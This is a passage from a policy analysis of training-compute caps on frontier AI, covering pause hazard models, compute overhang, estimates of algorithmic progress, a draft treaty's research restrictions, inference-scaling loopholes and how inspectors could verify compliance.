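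*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, includes a scenario with a steep rise in danger of this kind over the 18 months from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A given gain in capability is nine times as dangerous at the end as at the start, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumed these proportions for illustration. If they are anywhere near right, how much a cap protects depends more on which gain it prevents than on how large that gain is.

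### When a pause gives safety research time

Gan uses the scenario to work out when a pause lowers the risk of losing control of AI. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up each month that an AI model is in use, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger one. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues because people keep using the existing model. During the pause, safety researchers may learn things that make every later model less dangerous.

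The value of a month's pause is

v = mA − w

and a pause of δ months changes the total hazard, H, by

ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m] × v

- w is the monthly hazard of the existing model when the pause begins.
- A is all the hazard still to come if nobody pauses.
- m is the amount by which safety knowledge grows each month. One unit of knowledge multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

The chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). The expression in square brackets converts the pause from calendar months into effective months, which are fewer because the hazard of waiting falls as researchers learn.

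A pause lowers risk when mA is greater than w, meaning a month of learning removes more future hazard than a month of waiting adds. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and ΔH = δw, so the pause only adds exposure.

The formula requires strong assumptions. After the pause, the laboratory has to follow exactly the path it would have taken without one, and not use any chips it gained in the meantime to go faster. What researchers learn from today's models has to protect equally well against later ones. And the danger has to end when the period does, perhaps because an AI that surpasses experts and remains under control helps keep its successors safe.

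In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75%, which makes A equal to 1.386 at the start. The first model's hazard is only 0.00235 a month, and m is 0.086, so a month's pause lowers the total hazard by 0.117. A 12-month pause counts as about 7.5 effective months and lowers the total hazard by 0.875, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

This is not evidence that a real pause would work so well, because Gan chose m to fit the 75% and the 40%. Both figures are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

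Under the formula, holding back an unimpressive model can protect a great deal even if little is lost by doing so, provided that dangerous models would have followed and researchers use the time well. This is because the exposure added by waiting depends on the current model, while the protection depends on all later models. In the scenario, the value of a month's pause is highest at the start and turns negative after 15.9 months.

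Safety researchers might learn more from stronger models, which would be a reason to pause later. Gan tests this by assuming that research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves from the first day to month 9.2. But pausing immediately is nearly as good, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, compared with 47.9 for the later pause.

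A plateau reduces A, the danger still to come. With the scenario's values for w and m, a pause at the start lowers risk as long as A is above about 0.027, so the plateau would have to remove 98% of the future hazard before the pause became harmful. A permanent plateau might do that, but then a training cap wouldn't give safety researchers extra time, because they would have the same years to study the same models without it. It wouldn't add exposure either, since people would keep using those models anyway. So the argument about time, like the argument about insurance, matters only if the plateau might end.

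The protection also depends on what companies do with the chips they would have used for capability research. If they move those chips to safety research, a month's pause at the start of the scenario is worth 0.255. If they use all their research chips to serve customers, including the chips already used for safety, the same pause is worth about 0.057. A cap with no provision for safety research could easily produce the second result.

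Many caps would slow development instead of stopping it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this case in the same scenario. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the 18-month period by only about four months, because total compute keeps growing. The first month of delay, starting from full speed, lowers the total hazard by about 0.083. Here too the gain comes from safety research, because without it, spending longer at each level of capability only adds exposure.

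### The jump when a cap ends

A pause can also create risks that appear when it ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train systems with far more compute than anyone could have used before. This situation, called a compute overhang, may cause years of progress to arrive at once, leaving people little time to find the faults in one generation of models before the next appears.

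A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a three-year pause during which three new generations of chips come out. If each is four times better than the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute after the pause. By Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, using that much more compute would remove almost half of a model's reducible error in one step. If returns were much flatter, with an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.155, it would remove about a fifth.

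An overhang is therefore less dangerous during a plateau. The danger returns if somebody discovers a method that makes large runs worthwhile again, because all the accumulated chips become useful at once. In the insurance example, the cap averts 100 units of harm when the plateau breaks, and a sudden jump would offset some of them. The cap would still be worth its expected cost if the jump offset no more than 48 units.

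How many chips accumulate depends on the kind of limit. According to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a pause would reduce investment in hardware, research and infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field, so developers would still face those bottlenecks when the pause ended. This is a good argument about a halt to building data centres, but a weaker one about a cap on training runs, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers and could switch them to training later.

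The effect of a cap also depends on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats a sudden end to a cap on training compute as plausible but far from inevitable. The cap might expire on a set date, end when some condition is met, or be lifted because the government changes its mind. A government that raised the cap in steps would avoid most of the jump. If companies can escape a national cap by moving abroad, they keep training there, which reduces the overhang but also makes the cap less protective.

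*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical precedents and found that overhang is uncommon. Land speed records showed partial overhang, but the faster progress didn't last. This is only mildly reassuring, since few technologies depend on an input that improves as quickly as AI chips.

In Gan's model, catching up quickly after a pause can even lower risk. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the laboratory waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, even if safety researchers learn nothing. But this result assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends only on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly developers build it. People who worry about overhang think haste is itself dangerous, and if they are right, the reduction in risk could disappear.

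### Training the inspectors first

A cap adopted during a plateau could give inspectors practice while the stakes were low. Companies would have to declare their large clusters and open them to visits when they had little to gain from the forbidden runs. If the plateau then ended, the inspectors would already know where the chips were and might be the first to notice that it had.

But governments can train inspectors without forbidding anything. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. The AI Futures Project reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something similar in an open letter in the summer of 2026. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately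 pace the frontier" of automated AI development, so that somebody could use them later.

In the insurance example, building this capacity without a cap amounts to waiting, and waiting is more attractive when a government has inspectors because it is less likely to act too late. The cap's remaining advantage is that it is already law. If a legislature needs two years to pass a limit and a company needs three months for a dangerous run, inspectors could report the run but would have no power to stop it.

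### A case for delay that needs no plateau

Some arguments for holding back AI assume that its benefits would be enormous. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine an AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a chance that humanity dies out as soon as the AI takes over. They ask how large that chance could be before a planner acting for everyone would prefer never to build the AI:

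highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without the AI / welfare with a safe AI)

The planner would accept a 0.28% risk of losing everything, assuming a discount rate of 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At 1.5, there is a ceiling on the welfare that consumption can provide, so even very fast growth can't make up for a modest risk of such a loss. At a risk aversion of 1, which removes the ceiling, the planner would accept a risk of about 45%.

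The forgone growth makes much less difference. If the AI raised growth to only 5% a year, the acceptable risk would fall from 0.28% to 0.11%. A planner who thinks the risk is 5% would refuse in both cases, so this argument for restraint holds whether or not a plateau makes the benefits small.

Growiec and Prettner compare building the AI with never building it, a more drastic choice than a pause. Under the same assumptions, the planner would delay the AI by a year if the risk were above about 0.35%, even if the AI became no safer, because everyone would get another year of life before facing the risk. In Gan's model, by contrast, waiting adds some risk from existing systems, so a pause without learning helps only if the faster catch-up afterwards removes more risk than the wait adds.

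The 0.28% figure also depends on the minimum level of consumption, below which life has negative value in the formula and at which it has none. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like annual consumption in dollars measured against a minimum of one dollar. On that assumption, people already have more than 99% of the welfare that consumption could ever bring them, so faster growth would add almost nothing. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9%. Estimates of the danger fall on both sides of that figure, so the case for delay would depend on which of them is right.

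## What a compute cap does to algorithmic research

Researchers need compute to test new training methods, so a cap may slow their work as well as limit the size of models. Critics of caps could object that this would stifle useful research, and society would lose better methods along with bigger models. They could also make the opposite objection, that a cap would hardly slow research, so developers could reach the forbidden level of capability within a few years using a permitted amount of compute.

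The stronger one of these objections is, the weaker the other, because a cap does more harm if it stops algorithmic research but soon becomes useless if it leaves that research alone. Both objections can still hold in a milder form, since a cap might slow research enough to do harm but not enough to last.

### Why methods matter more on a plateau

Under the scaling law in *Meek Models*, halving a model's reducible error takes nearly 90 times as much compute. If the exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.155, it would take a million times as much, which nobody could buy. A developer in that position would have to look for better methods instead. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues more generally that when returns to compute diminish, progress depends on how often developers can double the useful work they get from the same hardware.

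On a plateau, a method that only saves compute does little to improve performance, because extra compute adds little. If methods improve threefold a year, a 90-fold saving takes about four years and a million-fold saving takes more than twelve. A developer would gain more from a method that makes performance rise faster with compute or raises its ceiling, as Khatri and colleagues did in reinforcement learning, and such a method could also end the plateau.

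Better methods may not fully replace growth in compute. In the sample Mertens and colleagues studied, frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as efficient. They think frontier progress may slow significantly as it relies more on methods.

### How much compute new methods have needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure how a compute cap would affect algorithmic research. He listed the 36 pretraining techniques that developers used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. The techniques range from new architectures to ways of filtering data and spreading a training run over many chips.

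For each technique, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The total for the Transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, was about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and the cap in MIRI's draft treaty is 25,000 times higher.

He then counted how many of the 36 techniques researchers could have developed under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100 chips, half the largest cluster the treaty exempts from inspection. Nine techniques took almost no compute to develop, mostly because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model.

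Barnett considers caps on all the operations a researcher may use in some period, whereas most proposals limit each training run. A paper's experiments can together exceed a limit that no single run exceeds, so a cap on single runs would probably have ruled out fewer techniques.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same of American export controls on chips, because rival countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But among techniques that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the median technique of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett writes that caps at those levels might slow research, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in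 2025.

### What the dataset may miss

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, so they understate how much compute researchers used. They may not understate how much researchers needed, because with less compute, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

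The dataset also misses much of the testing of ideas at scale, which often happens in later papers or inside companies. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Ho thinks that reasoning training, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Under a tight cap, researchers could have written down the idea without finding out that it worked.

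Barnett left out post-training and closed models, whose developers often work at the largest scales. He also gave every technique equal weight. If one technique out of 36 accounts for most of the progress, the share of techniques that a cap rules out is a poor guide to how much progress the cap prevents.

Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty, and the finding that caps alone are too weak supports the treaty's restrictions on research. However, he acknowledges that several of the omissions he lists would make caps look weaker than they are.

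### Gains that depend on scale

The best evidence that a cap would slow progress comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes all three people who wrote *Meek Models*. They tried to explain an earlier estimate, by Ho and others, that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In one study, researchers took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including other improvements from the literature, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

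Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives the Transformer an advantage of about 350 times. The other change, a better balance between model size and data, gave a factor of 3.7. All the changes together give a factor of 3,360, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

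The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If a series of models shares one modern design and uses more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the models stay twice as efficient throughout, so there is no growth. Because the design never changes, the apparent growth comes entirely from larger runs, and a compute cap would end it.

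A cap might therefore remain effective for longer than the usual rates of algorithmic progress suggest, because researchers measured those rates while compute was growing. It would also sacrifice more progress. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on compute, including legal ones, may "substantially slow" algorithmic progress. Developers would lose the gains that existing methods bring at larger scales, and might not recognise new methods that perform only slightly better, or even worse, than existing ones in small tests.

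The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Barnett measured the compute needed to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a method helps at different scales. Eight chips were enough to invent the Transformer, but its largest benefits came later, in much bigger runs. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't stop someone from inventing a successor, and it would allow runs far larger than the 2023 budgets at which the Transformer's estimated advantage is 350-fold. Such a cap could therefore work for years and then lose most of its effect because of a single invention.

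Ho points out that the extrapolation in Gundlach and colleagues' study is a weakness. Their LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they extended the results by about five orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the total is sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve with scale, and their study excludes reinforcement learning. Ho adds that AI improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

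Beren Millidge makes the case for data in the essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

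If data drives progress, a training cap slows research less, because researchers can test a new data filter on small models. But the gains might be smaller on large models, which can benefit from lower-quality text. The datasets were also mostly selected from the same web archive, so this kind of progress has a limit. Patel and Han think research on model design mainly made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory. Nobody would need that benefit under a cap.

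### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, gives estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3x to 60x per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly 2x to 6x, and some studies find even lower rates. Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft, has guessed 20x.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
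| Patel and Han | 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 | Public data and designs, on small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | | Pretraining, 2012–2023, largely extrapolated |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | Pretraining |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | All training, including post-training |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | Mostly pretraining |

The estimates vary partly because data is scarce. A common method is to compare models that reached the same score at different dates and measure how quickly the compute they used fell. Outsiders often don't know the compute, and only a few models reach any given score. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that pair over a year would give an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

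Other estimates use statistical models, some of which assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. But Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that assuming equal methods could make one of Ho's estimates up to nine times too high.

The estimates also measure different things. Some include distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, three estimates agree on a roughly 3- to 4-fold improvement a year, but two measure the cost of training and the third measures the cost of running a model, which fell mostly because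 of distillation.

Distillation helps developers catch up with existing models but not go beyond them. *GATE* (2025) likewise allows that better methods may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. A capped developer could then match today's best models quickly but take much longer to surpass them. If the first catastrophically dangerous model is one that nobody has trained yet, a cap would prevent it for longer than the highest estimates imply.

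### How long a fixed threshold lasts

The table gives the time until developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP (the treaty's cap) or 10²² FLOP to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

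If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, training a model with this capability fits under the cap after about four years, or after about two if it improves tenfold. In the last column, a cluster small enough to escape inspection could train the model in a week. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to inspect ever smaller clusters. An exemption for sixteen chips would have to shrink to a single chip after two and a half years at the threefold rate, or after 14 months at the tenfold rate.

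These calculations assume that methods keep improving at the same rate under the cap. To help assess that assumption, Cunningham and colleagues' model can be used to examine whether AI could keep speeding up its own development by doing more of the research itself, without any growth in training compute or other outside inputs. This would require each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since early 2025, based on engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues consider exaggerated.

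Below 15%, improvement in methods gradually slows when the other inputs stay fixed, so a cap would last longer than the table suggests. But the figure has been rising. A cap on single runs also lets companies buy more chips for experiments and for AI systems that do research. It is unclear whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive.

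Secrecy could also keep a cap effective for longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that companies may keep their best methods secret, which would delay small developers' use of them. Secrecy wouldn't stop a capped company from using its own discoveries.

### Restrictions on research

The treaty's answer is to restrict the research itself. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
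- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor and report controlled activities. Countries couldn't fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

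Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it in this case. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Sudden jumps could undermine the treaty without warning, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress. An approach other than deep learning might also need far less compute.

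Enforcement would focus on people. Under Article IX, inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check supervised training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

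*The Closing Window* concedes that enforcement may be difficult. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less. Barnett still thinks governments would need some restrictions to hold AI back for "more than a few months". He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Although a government can lower a compute threshold at any time, it can't remove a published method from public knowledge.

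If these restrictions worked, a cap could last for decades, but it would no longer be true that the limit gives up little. On the assumed plateau, scaling no longer helps, so better methods are the main remaining source of progress, and Article VIII forbids the ones that would improve general-purpose AI most. Merali projects that better methods would further raise productivity even if training compute were frozen. A cap on training runs alone would preserve most of that gain on a plateau. Adding the research restrictions would give up much of it, though the exemption for particular applications would save some. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities, because they consider the alternative worse.

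A shorter pause might not need Article VIII's limits on research. After two years, a training run at the cap would match one with nine times the compute using the original methods if methods improved threefold a year, and one with a hundred times the compute if they improved tenfold. A government that didn't restrict research would have to set its cap low enough to allow for that gain, which would mean giving up more AI capability from the start.

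## Capability gains that a training cap does not reach

A company that gains little from larger pretraining runs will spend its money on something else. Suppose another $100 million would buy one point on a capability index through pretraining, or four points through longer reasoning. The company will choose longer reasoning, so a law against larger pretraining runs removes only an option it had already rejected. During a pretraining plateau, a cap therefore sacrifices little progress and does little to slow it, because progress is coming from other methods. Today, larger runs still bring gains, so a cap would block some progress and divert some to other methods.

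Developers have plenty of compute to divert. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took only 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, compared with about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. Chips tend to be less busy during research than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending. Some of that research also prepares for bigger runs and would lose its purpose under a cap.

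### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can also make several attempts and choose the best. These methods don't change the model's parameters, so they don't add to its training compute. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 97%.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that raising inference compute 100- to 1,000-fold above the most compute-efficient level usually makes up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. They recommend that governments account for inference when they calculate thresholds. According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, the EU's AI Act, the American executive order (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary code attach no obligation to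 inference compute.

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using more compute at inference could break the approach of governing AI by training thresholds. In his example, 10,000 times the usual inference compute raises a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained with 10²⁷. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first model falls below it and the second above it. Many methods of using extra inference compute stopped helping well before a 10,000-fold increase, but Ord expected this limit to ease, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

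Longer reasoning requires extra compute for every question, whereas a model only has to be trained once. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might have 100 billion parameters. It needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would occupy an H100 chip for 33 minutes at full speed. The sixteen chips that MIRI's draft treaty exempts from inspection could produce at most about 700 such answers a day.

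That is too few to serve a large market, but it may be enough for a laboratory with a few hard problems, or for someone planning a single attack. Ord makes a similar point about companies. If a company reaches a new level of capability by using a hundred times as much inference per task, its chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as if the improvement had come from training alone. A training cap could therefore still slow the spread of a capability that it failed to prevent.

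### Ord's repair

A threshold that counted inference would have to depend on how people use a model. Ord sees this as a serious problem because existing thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models rather than dangerous uses. He suggests keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He admits this is more complicated and less clear-cut.

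His own rule of thumb provides a test. The two thresholds are two orders of magnitude apart, and each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 of pretraining. The gap therefore allows for about 700 times the usual inference. Beyond that, a reasoning model below the lower threshold can outperform an ordinary model at the upper one. Allowing for more inference requires a lower second threshold:

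| Inference, compared with usual | Lower threshold needed to match 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 times | 8 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 times | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 100,000 times | 3 × 10²² |

At 10,000 times the usual inference, the repair would have to cover a model as small as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At 100,000 times, it would have to cover models that sixteen H100s could train in about three weeks at full speed. These figures probably overstate the problem, since a very small model may gain nothing from 100,000 times the usual inference. But a regulator would have to find out where the gains stop for each new generation of methods.

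The repair also relies on the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models, which is disappearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report reasoning tokens separately, as Ansari notes, which suggests that reasoning has become a standard feature of commercial models. If nearly every new model has it, the lower threshold becomes the only one that matters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also points out that the extra training needed for longer reasoning can be very small. A developer could release a model without this training and leave a customer to add it, so the law would need to specify which of them was responsible.

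If the lower threshold were a ban, it would stop companies from training even modestly sized new reasoning models. It would close part of the gap in the cap's coverage by forbidding products that people want, in addition to the giant training runs that were no longer worthwhile.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning takes place before release, so a cap on total training compute can cover it, depending on the cap's wording. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the American order counted fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. They recommended counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute.

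Scaling reinforcement learning also runs into a cap sooner than longer reasoning does. According to Epoch AI, developers said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two years before they ran short of compute. If reinforcement learning is the main source of progress once pretraining plateaus, a cap on total FLOP will restrict that progress and prevent its benefits.

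Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts at its tasks, not to adjusting its parameters afterwards. A cap that counted only the adjustments would miss that compute. Whether a cap counts generation also matters when a developer has a reasoning model write proofs or programs, keeps the correct ones, and trains a new model on them.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, shows how far this process can go. Its network started with no knowledge of the game and played 25,000 games against itself, using a search program to look ahead before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured, so that it could find them without searching, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days, the network played at the level of a human professional without any search, and far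 better than any human with it.

Ord thinks developers might improve language models in this way, though the process could stall early or work only in subjects such as mathematics. A limit on each round of training would let total compute keep growing, so a cap that restrained the total would have to count the compute used in every round, including the searches.

Under a cap on new training runs, developers can still distill existing large models into smaller ones. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

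Distillation mostly helps developers catch up with existing models. It could also advance the frontier if the teacher model reasons for a long time and the student model learns to reach the same answers quickly, as happened with AlphaGo Zero.

### Better software and new architectures

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer writes a program that passes its output to other software, returns the results, stores notes for later and prompts the model for the next step. Such a program might let the model run code, read the error message and try again. Better programs can make the same model more useful without any more training.

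Even some supporters of data-centre moratoriums concede that a halt would limit only some of the sources of capability gains. It would restrict training and, to some extent, longer reasoning. But people could still write better agent software, instructions and tests of a model's work, and redesign databases and websites for AI systems to use. All of this is text and ordinary code, which inspectors can't see from a satellite and a liberal democracy could hardly forbid.

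One reply is that these gains still need hardware, which is largely true of running the software. An agent that takes a million tokens to finish a task needs a thousand times as much compute as a chatbot that answers in a thousand tokens. If the number of chips stayed fixed, companies could not run as many of these agents as customers wanted.

The reply is weaker when applied to developing the software. Suppose a programmer uses a 100-billion-parameter model to test a new agent on 500 tasks, 20 times each, at a million tokens per attempt. The whole test takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/500 of the treaty's training cap. A chip shortage would therefore do more to limit how many people benefit from an improvement than to prevent programmers from finding one.

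Even a fixed stock of chips may do more work over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Some of the difference may come from newer chips better suited to running agents, and a halt to new hardware would stop that part of the growth.

Software may also add less capability than these examples suggest. The easiest improvements to a fixed model probably come first, and large teams of agents may not work well until the underlying model gets better. In that case, a training cap would indirectly limit some software gains. Nobody has measured how much more software can improve a fixed model.

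A more efficient architecture could also allow capability gains under a training cap. The cap would still apply, since it counts operations whatever the model's design, but lawmakers would have set its level with today's designs in mind. *The Closing Window* calls a dramatically more efficient approach to AI speculative. If somebody found one, governments could lower the cap, but that would also restrict harmless projects that still used the old design.

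### What inspectors can observe

If developers move from training to other uses of the same chips, inspectors have to tell these uses apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how rival governments could do this, starting by tracking the chips. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could record new ones at the source, count existing ones during visits and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could do this with existing technology if they were allowed into the sites.

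Other evidence comes from electricity meters, customs data and cloud billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates all of these, along with physical inspection, as usable now. They reveal more about how much computing takes place than about its purpose. Heavy power use could mean AI training or a climate simulation, and no published study reports how often inspectors would confuse the two. Software that classifies work from a cluster's power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator wasn't trying to mislead it.

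Inspectors can't yet rely on a chip to report how many operations it has performed for a given model. Some chips have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model also needs more research. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

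In the meantime, a data centre could keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors would check samples of the register and work out whether the unaccounted-for time was enough for a forbidden run. This is harder when the cap is lower. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed takes about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations. To rule out a run of that size over a year, the register would have to account reliably for more than 99% of the site's time, compared with a little over a fifth for a cap of 10²⁶.

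If the chips were idle, inspectors could check that they were off. *The Closing Window* mentions shutting chips down as a last resort, but notes that this would end the economic benefits of running existing models. Allowing those models to keep running keeps the economic cost of a training cap low, but it also makes the cap hard to verify.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to separate training from inference. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but allow only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for efficient training across many groups. Ansari is more sceptical, because building such limits into chips remains speculative and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Even if the limits worked, they would not restrict longer reasoning, because they are meant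 to leave inference unrestricted.

Monitoring inference is harder still. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, according to *The Closing Window*. The leading open models fit in about a terabyte of storage, so if a government orders one deleted, nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained. He adds that if dangerous levels of reasoning need a lot of compute, they may be possible only in large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

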